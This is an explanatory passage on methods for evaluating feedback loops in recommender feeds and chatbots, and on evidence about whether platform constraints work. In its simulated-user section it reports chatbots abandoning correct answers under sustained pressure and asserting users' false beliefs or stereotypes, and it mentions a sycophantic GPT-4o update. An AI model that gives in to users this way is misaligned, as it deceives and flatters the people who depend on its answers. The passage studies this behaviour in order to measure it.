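The cheapest evaluation needs no users at all. DECAI, the model by Ibrahim and colleagues that treats the AI as a controller and the user as the process, includes a five-stage procedure for assessing an interface. Ibrahim and colleagues demonstrate it on TikTok's "not interested" button, with young people as the users:

1. Describe the users' abilities, technical skill, knowledge of the subject, circumstances and emotional state. Young people may be sensitive to social approval and may judge a video by how popular its source is.
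2. List the features that present outputs or collect responses, note what each one encourages or discourages, and choose one to study. The hard-to-find button discourages people from reporting disinterest.
3. Predict the effect within one cycle. Most young users will not find the button, so the system will treat their viewing of harmful videos as interest.
4. Predict how the effect changes over many cycles. Someone deep in a rabbit hole may eventually go looking for the button, in which case its position matters less.
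5. Find out how often the system presents outputs, collects responses and updates itself, which usually takes inside information.

The procedure produces hypotheses, which Ibrahim and colleagues recommend testing through online experiments and long-term studies. For example, a company could move the button to a spot beside the "like" button for a random half of new accounts. A month later, it could compare how often people in each half had pressed the button and how much of the unwanted topic they still received. Both measurements are necessary because a more visible button could attract more presses without changing the feed.

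The main weakness is that assessors choose which users, features and effects to consider, so they won't test for harms they don't think of. Earlier research gives them little help with the fourth stage. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 27 articles on harmful interface designs, and only about a quarter addressed long-term effects, mostly in passing.

### A record of what designers expect

Designers can also write down what they expect a system to do once it is running. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, which designers revise for as long as the system is in use. The document covers three kinds of feedback. Control feedback is the system's reaction to the current situation, as when a chatbot chooses its next word based on the conversation so far. Behaviour feedback changes the system itself, for example through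 retraining on users' ratings. Exogenous feedback changes the world around the system, as when chatbots alter how people search the web.

A Reward Report has six sections. The entries below are invented, for a companion app that learns from ratings.

| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | The company behind the app and the date it began rewarding high ratings |
| Optimisation intent | High ratings should mean that conversations help, but flattery may also raise them |
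| Institutional interface | Users, their families, and therapists whose work the app may partly replace |
| Implementation | The app retrains every month on ratings from users who agree to share them |
| Evaluation | Simulated conversations before release and a six-month trial afterwards |
| System maintenance | Designers review the report every three months, or at once if night-time use rises by 20% |

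The last section also contains a changelog, which records each update, the reason for it and what the designers have learned. A model card, the more common kind of documentation, describes a model at one point in time. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), describing a deployed system in reinforcement learning terms can be useful even if its designers never used that method, because the system still takes in data from its surroundings to serve some goal.

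Triggers such as the 20% rise matter because they define in advance what counts as a warning. With a trigger agreed beforehand, OpenAI could have given more weight to testers' doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report on BlenderBot 3, a 2022 Meta chatbot that learned from users' feedback. They asked, among other things, how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead the designers to take it offline, and who could veto its operation. A Reward Report does not measure any effect on users. It also relies on designers to keep it current and admit their mistakes, which a company facing lawsuits may be reluctant to do.

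### Long conversations with simulated users

Simulated users let developers test a chatbot in thousands of long conversations before anyone uses it. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test for sycophancy. Each conversation opens with a question that contains a false assumption or a stereotype, and a language model plays a user who firmly believes it. After every reply, the simulated user chooses one of 24 tactics, such as claiming that everybody knows the belief is true, and writes a new one-sentence challenge. Another model scores how firmly the chatbot holds to the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0, called a collapse, means the chatbot has asserted the false belief as its own view. The conversation ends at a collapse or after 25 turns.

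The table shows the share of questions on which four commercial models had collapsed.

| Model | False assumptions, 5 turns | False assumptions, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false assumptions include a few questions (2 to 8%) on which the chatbot did not start with the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored the results, which may have biased its own. Even so, conversation length has a large effect. GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed no stereotypes in five turns, but it endorsed 20% of them in 25 turns.

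It also mattered whether the simulated user could adapt. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of false assumptions within five turns when the user's challenges were scripted, and on 50% when the user adapted them to the model's replies. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning as it collapsed, at least half of the cases still contained the correct position. Many collapses were therefore concessions to the user rather than failures of knowledge.

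But the test covers only half of the loop, the user's effect on the chatbot. Its simulated user is told never to concede, so the test can't show how an agreeable chatbot affects a person who could still change their mind. *FIGS* (2026) criticises such interrogations as extreme and repetitive. Its own simulated users apply everyday pressure over ten turns, for example by mentioning their anxiety about a performance review. It scores sycophancy separately from whether the chatbot acknowledges what the user has shared, so that a reply does not count as sycophantic just for being kind.

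ImpactBench covers a wider range of effects, with 809 measures of behaviour that could help or harm a user psychologically, physically or socially. Ten leading models avoided the specified harmful behaviours in 53.1% of evaluations overall. But its conversations last only six turns, and the results from SPINE suggest this may be too short for some failures to appear.

### How well simulated users match people

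All these tests assume that simulated users behave enough like real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked this in customer service. They asked 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, and gave 31 simulators the same tasks with the same AI agent. People and GPT-4o, one of the simulators, wrote quite differently:

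| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |

The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to people, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers volunteered more information and complained less, which made the tasks easier.

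Better instructions do not reliably fix this. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more realistic persona, some features moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, while real ones wrote 12.8. Changing the prompt altered surface statistics like this one, but software could still easily tell simulated searchers from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

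None of these comparisons involved people seeking companionship over months. They provide no evidence on whether a simulated user's beliefs or attachments change as a person's would, and evaluating a slow loop with simulated users depends on this. One safeguard is to check the simulated results against people. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted human-like behaviours in five-turn simulated conversations, then tested whether the counts corresponded to the impressions of 1,101 people who talked to either a highly or a minimally human-like system.

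### Trials that follow people over time

A longitudinal randomised trial randomly assigns people to different versions of a system and follows them for weeks or months. It can show the average effect of the assignment over that period. To isolate the loop's effect, researchers need a comparison group that uses the same product without its adaptation, such as a chatbot without memory.

Researchers could evaluate feeds using a yoked control, a method from biofeedback research. Each person in the comparison group would receive the sequence of videos that the system had chosen for someone in the adaptive group. Both groups would see the same videos, but only the adaptive group's responses would affect what came next. A difference in outcomes between the groups would show the effect of having a feed respond to one's own behaviour, including the effect of a better match to one's tastes. This method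 doesn't work for chatbots, because a reply to somebody else's message would make no sense.

Dropout is the main threat to an evaluation's accuracy. Suppose a companion app makes 20 of 500 users lonelier by 3 points each and leaves the rest unchanged, so that average loneliness rises by 0.12 points. If 15 of those 20 stop answering the surveys, the average among the remaining 485 users rises by only 0.03 points. The people a product harms may well be the most likely to leave a study of it, or the least able to continue.

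### Randomising each adaptation

A micro-randomised trial repeatedly randomises what the same person receives. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2019) used this design to test HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to move more. For six weeks, the app randomised up to five times a day whether each of 44 adults received a suggestion suited to their circumstances. This allowed up to 9,240 randomisations (44 people × 42 days × 5), which is why a small trial can measure short-term effects.

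On average, a suggestion increased steps in the next 30 minutes by 14%, although the statistical evidence was borderline. The increase was 66% at the start of the study and shrank over time. The design therefore let researchers see both whether the adaptation worked and how people's response to it changed. They would have missed that change if they had only compared two groups at the end of six weeks.

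The method suits systems that choose a moment to intervene. *Behavioral Sensing and Intervention Paradigm* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies of technology for healthier eating and found that 73.7% involved interventions of this kind. A feed could use the method by ignoring a viewer's last response at randomly chosen moments and recording what the viewer watches next.

Carry-over from earlier suggestions limits what such a trial can show. A suggestion on Monday may make someone more likely to ignore one on Tuesday, and every participant receives suggestions at some times and none at others. The trial therefore measures the effect of one more suggestion on people who already receive some. It cannot show how using the app for a year would affect them.

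### Holdout groups and their friends

Companies can measure slower effects with a long-term holdout group, a random set of users who go without a feature for months or years. Twitter used one in its long-running experiment with chronological feeds. A holdout group shows how users with and without the feature come to differ, but the comparison is less reliable on social platforms, where users in one group affect those in the other.

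The earlier example of two friends shows how much this can matter. Each friend picks up a tenth of the other's interest each round, and the adaptive feed has a gain of 0.5. Suppose an experiment puts one friend in each group.

| Situation | Interest after 20 rounds with the adaptive feed | Interest after 20 rounds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both friends have the same feed | 2.65 | 0.12 |
| One friend is in each group | 1.20 | 0.60 |

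The experiment measures a difference of 0.60. Giving the adaptive feed to both friends instead of neither would make a difference of 2.53, more than four times as large. The experiment's figure is smaller because the friend in the holdout group picks up interest from the friend with the feed, who gets less encouragement in return than if both had it.

Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If a new ranking promotes half of the musicians on a service, they may gain listeners at the expense of the other half. The experiment would then show a large benefit that would disappear if the ranking promoted everyone.

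Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole groups of friends to the same version. This works as far as influence stays within the groups, but it leaves fewer independent units to compare, so the estimates are less precise. It also doesn't address the effects of creators who write for the algorithm's much larger audience, or of a model that learns from users of both versions.

### Scripted accounts and counterfactual bots

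Outsiders usually cannot randomise a platform's features, but they can open accounts and script their behaviour. Scripted accounts, such as those run on TikTok by Kaplan and colleagues and by Pecher and colleagues, show how a feed responds to a known signal. Their main weakness is that the scripted behaviour may not resemble any real user's. A feed full of partisan videos also does not prove that the recommender made viewing more partisan, because a real person with the same history might have sought out even more of them without the recommender.

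Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed bots to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. From a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing a research company had recorded, they selected 125 viewing histories, mostly of people who watched far-right videos. They gave each history to four bots. All four watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One chose the top recommendation in the sidebar, one chose a random recommendation from the sidebar, and one chose a random recommendation from the homepage.

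Comparing a person's path with that of a bot that follows recommendations separates the person's choices from the recommender's. If the bots end up with more partisan videos than the person does, the recommender is pushing people toward partisan videos. On average, the bots ended up with videos that were less partisan.

A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots with a far-right history began watching videos from a moderate user's history. Far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. These results give a rough measure of the barrier-to-exit that Rakova and Chowdhury described, and suggest that one service can contain feedback loops of different speeds.

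Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days and copied only desktop use. Another limitation is that the people in the panel had been using YouTube with its recommendations, which may already have influenced what they chose to watch. The method counts any such influence as the person's own preference. It can therefore show which way the recommender pushes someone with a given history, but not how much the recommender contributed to that history.

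### A test for counterfactual users

In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) propose a test in which an auditor creates pairs of hypothetical users. The users in each pair differ only in something that should make little difference to the feed, such as political leaning when the feed shows medical advice. The auditor runs the algorithm on both profiles and checks whether the two feeds differ too much. The auditor needs only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see how the algorithm works.

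Two otherwise identical people who were each shown one of the two feeds might later make different decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated. The algorithm is "decision-robust" if nobody could tell with high confidence from these decisions that the feeds came from different profiles. The auditor does not need to observe any decisions, because a feed can affect them only through its content. Decisions therefore cannot reveal a difference between the profiles that the content does not.

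The test treats a feed as m items drawn at random from a distribution with r unknown parameters, θ. The auditor estimates these parameters from each feed, and the algorithm fails if

(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ · I(θ₁) · (θ₁ − θ₂) ≥ (2/m) · χ²_r(1 − ε)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two estimates, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the parameters can be estimated from a feed. The number ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and χ²_r(1 − ε) is the corresponding cut-off from a standard statistical table.

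Suppose the only parameter is the share of weight-loss videos, and the profiles differ only because one viewer lingered on such a video yesterday. In feeds of 100 videos, the shares are 10% and 16%. The Fisher information is 1/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 11.1, so the left side is 0.06² × 11.1 = 0.04. With ε at 5%, the right side is 0.02 × 3.84 = 0.077, and the algorithm passes. With the same shares in feeds of 400 videos, the right side falls to 0.019 and the algorithm fails, because the same difference is less likely to arise by chance in longer feeds.

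Applying the test to viewing histories in this way in effect limits the gain. But each comparison covers only one pass through the loop. A six-point difference today may lead to different viewing, which makes the profiles differ more tomorrow. An auditor would have to repeat the test on profiles the loop had produced, such as those of scripted accounts after 30 days of use.

The choice of pairs is another weak point, because a feed can pass on every pair tested and still fail on an untested one. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) instead compares a user's filtered feed with a baseline feed based on that user's own choices. This avoids needing a second user but brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

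### Data from users and platforms

Data donation provides evidence about real people, who, unlike bots and hypothetical profiles, have tastes and beliefs that a loop could change. EU law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and researchers can ask volunteers to request this copy and share it, ideally along with answers to a survey. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou et al., 2024) used records of 9.2 million recommended videos from 347 users and found that average daily use rose the longer people had been on the app.

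Researchers can use donated records to reconstruct a trajectory over years, including the time before anyone thought of studying it. The records do not show what would have happened with a different feed, so they cannot establish whether TikTok caused the rise in use. The main threat to validity is self-selection, which also affected the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. Exports can also omit important data. A list of watched videos, for instance, does not include the recommendations that the person ignored.

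Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators require the largest platforms to explain how their recommender systems work and how the companies test them. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules that took effect on October 29, 2025. These requests could cover the results of A/B tests and holdout experiments, which would reveal more about the feedback loop than any data outsiders can collect.

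But a researcher has to know what to ask for, and a company that never ran a long holdout has no results to hand over. Companies can also ask regulators to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create security risks. Article 40 covers only very large platforms and search engines, so a companion app with a few million users falls outside it, even if its effect on each user is stronger.

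### An average that hides a loop

Complete data does not help if researchers look only at the average. Suppose that every user of a feed starts with an extra interest of 1. In each round, the feed multiplies this interest by 0.98 for 98% of users, so that it slowly fades, and by 1.10 for the other 2%, who are more susceptible.

| Round | 98% of users | 2% of users | Average of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
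| 10 | 0.82 | 2.59 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 6.73 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 17.45 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 45.26 | 1.34 |

After 30 rounds the average is 12% below where it started, although interest in the small group has grown about 17-fold. A company that stopped measuring after 20 rounds would see a 21% fall and might conclude that its feed calms users. The average does not pass its starting level until round 34. The problem never shows up in the median, the value for the user in the middle, because the median only follows the larger group.

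Analysing subgroups separately would reveal an effect limited to a small group of users, provided that researchers know which users to separate and have enough of them. If the group makes up 2% of users, a random sample of 1,000 people would include about 20 of them, or 10 in each arm of a two-arm trial. One solution is to recruit more of the people most likely to be at risk and then weight the results to represent all users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this with far-right viewing histories, which made up 1.12% of their data but 93 of the 125 histories selected for the main experiment.

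Researchers should also name the subgroups in advance. If they test 20 unrelated subgroups and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Often nobody knows in advance what makes a person susceptible, but repeated measurements allow researchers to estimate a factor for each person. In the table, the two groups have clearly separated by round 10, long before the average starts to rise. Real measurements are noisier, and some people's interest will grow by chance or for reasons unrelated to the feed. It is therefore useful to compare the share of people whose interest grows in the adaptive group with the share in a comparison group.

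Following individuals allows a shorter study, but a slow loop still takes time to detect. If the factor for the small group were 1.02 instead of 1.10, their interest would grow by only 22% in 10 rounds and take 35 rounds to double.

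## Do the constraints work once they are imposed?

Some constraints have changed what people saw without measurably changing what they thought, and at least one had the opposite of its intended effect. The strongest evidence comes from field experiments on feeds that compared random groups of users with and without a constraint. Evidence on time limits and similar tools comes largely from company records, which often count how many people turned a tool on.

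### Chronological feeds in the 2020 US election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of removing algorithmic ranking. For three months around the election, a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first, while others kept the default algorithm.

| Outcome | Effect of the chronological feed |
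|---|---|
| Time spent and activity | Substantially lower |
| Political content | Higher on both platforms |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Higher on both platforms |
| Uncivil content and slurs | Lower on Facebook |
| Content from moderate friends and politically mixed sources | Higher on Facebook |
| Polarisation and political knowledge | No significant change |

The chronological feed increased untrustworthy content because it removed a safeguard along with the ranking. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, Meta's algorithm ranks sources lower if they repeatedly share misinformation, which a chronological feed does not do. However, the chronological feed cut hateful and intolerant content almost in half. In a related experiment, removing reshared posts reduced news from untrustworthy sources but increased uncivil content.

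The comparison was also less stable than it appeared, because the control group's feed changed partway through the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm around this time to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a different Meta dataset, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

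Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithm's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the difference without them would have been only about 22% (0.591/0.76 = 0.78). This is a lower limit because changes starting on election day would have covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and it is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. The criticism also concerns what people saw more than what they believed.

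The emergency changes constrained the feed, and they seem to have worked. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company later withdrew the changes to promote growth.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A narrower constraint leaves the ranking in place and acts only on one kind of post. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested one on X without the platform's help. (The figures below come from this preprint. *Science* published a later version in 2025.) Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feed before they saw it.

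A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four. These posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to the feeds for the first three. It had two parts, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. The table shows feelings as differences from the control group on scales from 0 to 100.

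| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

With fewer hostile posts, the lasting gain in warmth was about 2 points out of 100, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Piccardi and colleagues equate this to about three years of change in American partisan feeling, which makes a small effect sound large. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

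The constraint had no statistically significant effect on time spent, visits, reposts or likes, and 74.2% of participants noticed no change. A platform might still lose some engagement, since the repost rate was 0.46% with fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in the control group. Piccardi and colleagues accept that a larger study might detect a difference. Any loss could be small because, in their data, hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general attracted more than other posts.

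Chronological feeds did not change polarisation in 2020, and neither did a related experiment that showed people a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that such changes are too diffuse to affect it. A chronological feed shows more political posts of every kind, and a post from the other side can be as hostile as one from the reader's own. But their study also differed from the earlier ones in platform, year and participants, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

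The extension also worked outside the recommender. X still chose the original posts and could learn from how people responded to the rearranged feed, but a week left little time for that to have an effect. If X adopted the rule permanently, its models would train on the behaviour of people using the constrained feed, and this trial could not show what the models would learn.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

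Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that a recommender on one of China's largest short-video platforms did learn from an attempt to protect its users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record friendly messages telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, it raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The increase ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

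Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and total use by 2.18%. Only 18.5% of the group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the effect on the people the campaign reached was much larger than the average. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use among those people nearly doubled. Eight weeks after the campaign, the whole group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

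In Luo and colleagues' explanation, the recommender underestimated before the campaign how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it received little evidence that could correct the estimate. The campaign put a celebrity video into the feed, some users watched it, and the system treated this as interest. The extra score ended with the campaign, but the new data continued to affect recommendations.

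Suppose a feed shows celebrity videos only to users who it estimates have at least a 30% chance of finishing one. Its estimate for one user is 25%, but the true figure is 60%. Each response moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards 100% if the user finishes the video and towards 0% if not. Without a campaign, the estimate stays at 25% because the user never sees a celebrity video. Now suppose a campaign forces a celebrity reminder into the feed. If the user finishes it, the estimate rises to 40%, and the feed starts showing celebrity videos on its own. If the user skips it, the estimate falls to 20%, and the feed still leaves them out. In this case, forcing a video into the feed can increase the number of celebrity videos the user gets afterwards but can't reduce it.

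Several results support this account. The campaign had no effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on live-stream viewing, which the video ranking does not control. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommended videos about games rose from about 3.9% to 4.1% in the treatment group, while the share about books fell. The topics that gained most were generally those already common in the feeds of celebrity fans.

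Other results fit the theory less well. The share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6% of its previous level over those weeks, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the system had learned that users liked celebrities. Some of the shift could reflect more night-time viewing, if people watch more gaming videos at night. The theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

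After the reminders, people became more likely to watch what the feed recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better selection within each topic. If the reminders had worked as advertising for celebrity content, they should have made people more willing to watch related topics in particular. The researchers cannot fully rule out that the friendly messages made people like the platform more. Randomisation establishes that the campaign increased late-night use, but the recommender's role is a plausible inference from the pattern of results.

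A platform could display reminders outside the feed, or keep responses to them out of the training data. Luo and colleagues did not test either. They suggest that companies could deliberately use similar campaigns to discover interests their systems have missed, which would turn a protective measure into a way of increasing use. The experiment measured use, not sleep or satisfaction, so it does not show whether people were worse off.

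### Counting users of a tool

TikTok's 2025 risk report states that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out keywords or hashtags by March of that year. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, object that this number does not show whether the filters work. Isola likewise criticizes TikTok for measuring its user tools in general by adoption rather than effect. Someone who filters "diet" may still receive weight-loss videos with other labels, and someone else may have used the filter only to avoid football results. To measure the effect, TikTok would need to compare how many unwanted videos people receive with and without the filter.

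Documents from American lawsuits against TikTok and Meta contain more useful figures. Chapman and Steinberg warn that the released material mostly supports the plaintiffs, that the companies have not yet had a full opportunity to respond, and that some documents are undated or cover only US users. One plaintiffs' expert report gives TikTok's adoption rates from January 2024 to January 2025:

| Tool | Share of users |
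|---|---|
| Daily screen-time limit reminder, on by default since 2023 | 77–91% |
| Screen-time breaks | About 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% |

The default made a large difference to adoption. Between 20% and 59% of users had said they wanted more tools to manage their time, but only 37% knew such tools existed. Another expert counted seven steps to change the settings. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break feature.

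High adoption still doesn't guarantee a large effect. TikTok's screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes at weekends, according to one expert's account of the company's A/B tests. Users whom TikTok predicted to be under 15 averaged about 104 minutes a day, so a 10-minute cut would be nearly 10% of their use. But a tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day, and the same cut would reduce their use by only about 4%.

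TikTok had also limited how effective these tools could be. Its leadership was willing to accept a drop of up to 5% in the time spent by groups such as minors and excessive users, and product teams tracked the tools against that limit. For a teenager who spends 242 minutes a day on the app, 5% is about 12 minutes, so a tool that cut use by an hour would have exceeded the limit.

Adoption figures can mislead even when they are accurate. For example, someone who swipes past the break reminder every night still counts as a user of the tool. In an undated internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the video that told them to take a break.

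Night-time notifications might be a better target for a default. According to an internal Instagram presentation, notifications triggered 33% of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. Some of these teenagers would have opened the app anyway, so turning notifications off would probably prevent less than 33% of sessions. Since 2023, TikTok has restricted push notifications after 9 p.m. for users aged 13 to 15 and after 10 p.m. for those aged 16 and 17. TikTok tests how such restrictions affect its business metrics, but Chapman and Steinberg found no results from these tests in either its risk reports or the court documents.

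Even fewer users leave the personalised feed. Only 0.2% of TikTok users choose the non-personalised version that EU law requires TikTok to offer, according to a Commission official quoted in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). The figure does not show why. Many people may prefer personalised videos, and others may not know about the alternative or may have tried it and found it dull. Whatever the reasons, offering a way to turn personalisation off can leave the feedback loop unchanged for almost every user.

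Evidence on the "not interested" button comes mainly from the Commission's preliminary finding that viewing time outweighs it, which TikTok disputes. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes a more direct test of the safeguards as a whole. Amnesty International found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including videos about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. This measures what reaches the user, but it doesn't show how much worse the feed would be without the safeguards. Dittmer wants companies to prove with specific evidence that their designs are safe, instead of giving what Dittmer calls vague assurances.

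### Reminders and withdrawals in chatbots

Several laws require chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine. This may not be enough to counter sycophancy, since labelling a reply as AI-written did not measurably weaken the effects of flattery in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Those experiments tested one label on one reply, and a reminder during a months-long relationship with a companion chatbot might work differently. A warning about flattery itself may help more, as it did for simulated users in a model by Chandra and colleagues.

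A provider can also change the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Whether a replacement appears less sycophantic depends partly on how long the test conversations last. The models that Tang and colleagues tested gave in far more often over 25 turns than over five. If a company reports an improvement from short conversations only, readers may learn little about how the model behaves in the long ones in which delusional spirals develop.

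China's rules on human-like AI services led two large companies to remove a feature altogether. According to the newspaper ABC Color, ByteDance and Alibaba announced early in the month the rules took effect that they were closing the custom AI agents in their apps Doubao and Qwen. Both apps had offered agents made by the companies and by users, who could adjust an agent's tasks, skills and style of conversation.

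The rules prohibit excessive flattery, emotional manipulation and encouraging dependence that harms real relationships. They also ban virtual relatives and companions for minors. But they exempt work assistants, customer service and educational tools that do not involve sustained emotional interaction. Closing the whole catalogue may therefore have removed agents that the rules exempt. To keep user-made agents, a company would have to check each one's personality and recheck it as people changed it, so closure may have been cheaper. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, gave a different justification, saying that agents require some understanding from their users and that current ones are not yet mature.

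The closures show that the rules changed what companies offered, but not that users became less dependent, because people could move to another service or try to recreate the relationship with the ordinary chatbot. Taking a break from AI slightly reduced loneliness in the trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, but those participants could not simply switch to another assistant.

Regulators have also got a feed company to remove a feature. TikTok Lite, a version of the app launched in France and Spain, gave people points for watching videos, liking content and inviting friends. The European Commission opened a case in April 2024, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to replace them with a similar scheme (444, *A TikTok visszavonja a jutalmazási funkcióját az EU-ban*, 2024). An authority can easily verify such a commitment by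 checking whether the rewards are still available, but that check doesn't measure any change in how much people watch.

### Comparing the kinds of constraint

The tests measured different outcomes, so their effects can't be ranked on a single scale, but they differ in how many people they reached and how much they cost.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Measured result | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
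| Information | Sleep reminders in the feed | Late-night use rose by 14.75% | The responses probably trained the recommender |
| User control | TikTok's non-personalised feed | 0.2% of users choose it | Users have to find it and give up personalisation |
| Default | TikTok's daily limit reminder | 77–91% adoption | Easy to dismiss |
| Change to the ranking | Fewer hostile posts on X | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.11 points | No significant loss of use |
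| Removal of ranking | Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram | No significant change in attitudes | Much less use and more untrustworthy content |

A constraint's average effect is the share of users it reaches multiplied by its average effect on them. Suppose an optional feed halves the time spent by the 0.2% of users who choose it, while a default reminder reduces use by 5% among 80% of users. The optional feed lowers average use by 0.1%, and the reminder lowers it by 4%. The optional feed could still be worthwhile if the few who choose it are those at greatest risk, but adoption figures don't show whether they are.

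Reduced use is harder to judge as a drawback. It means less advertising for the platform, but if people were using the app compulsively, reducing use is the purpose of the constraint. Luo and colleagues estimate that drastic measures, such as leaving Facebook or switching to a chronological feed, reduce use by roughly 20 to 50%. Some of that reduction may come from people escaping a habit, and some from people not seeing posts they would have valued. Measuring time spent cannot separate the two, so researchers running a trial would also need to ask people whether they were glad of the change.

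None of the tests in the table changed what a recommender was trained to maximise. Piccardi and colleagues came closest, but their extension rearranged posts that X's system had already selected. A platform that trained on explicit preferences for several months might find that people were more satisfied, or that they missed videos they enjoyed but would never have asked for. Creators would also have time to adapt to the new ranking.
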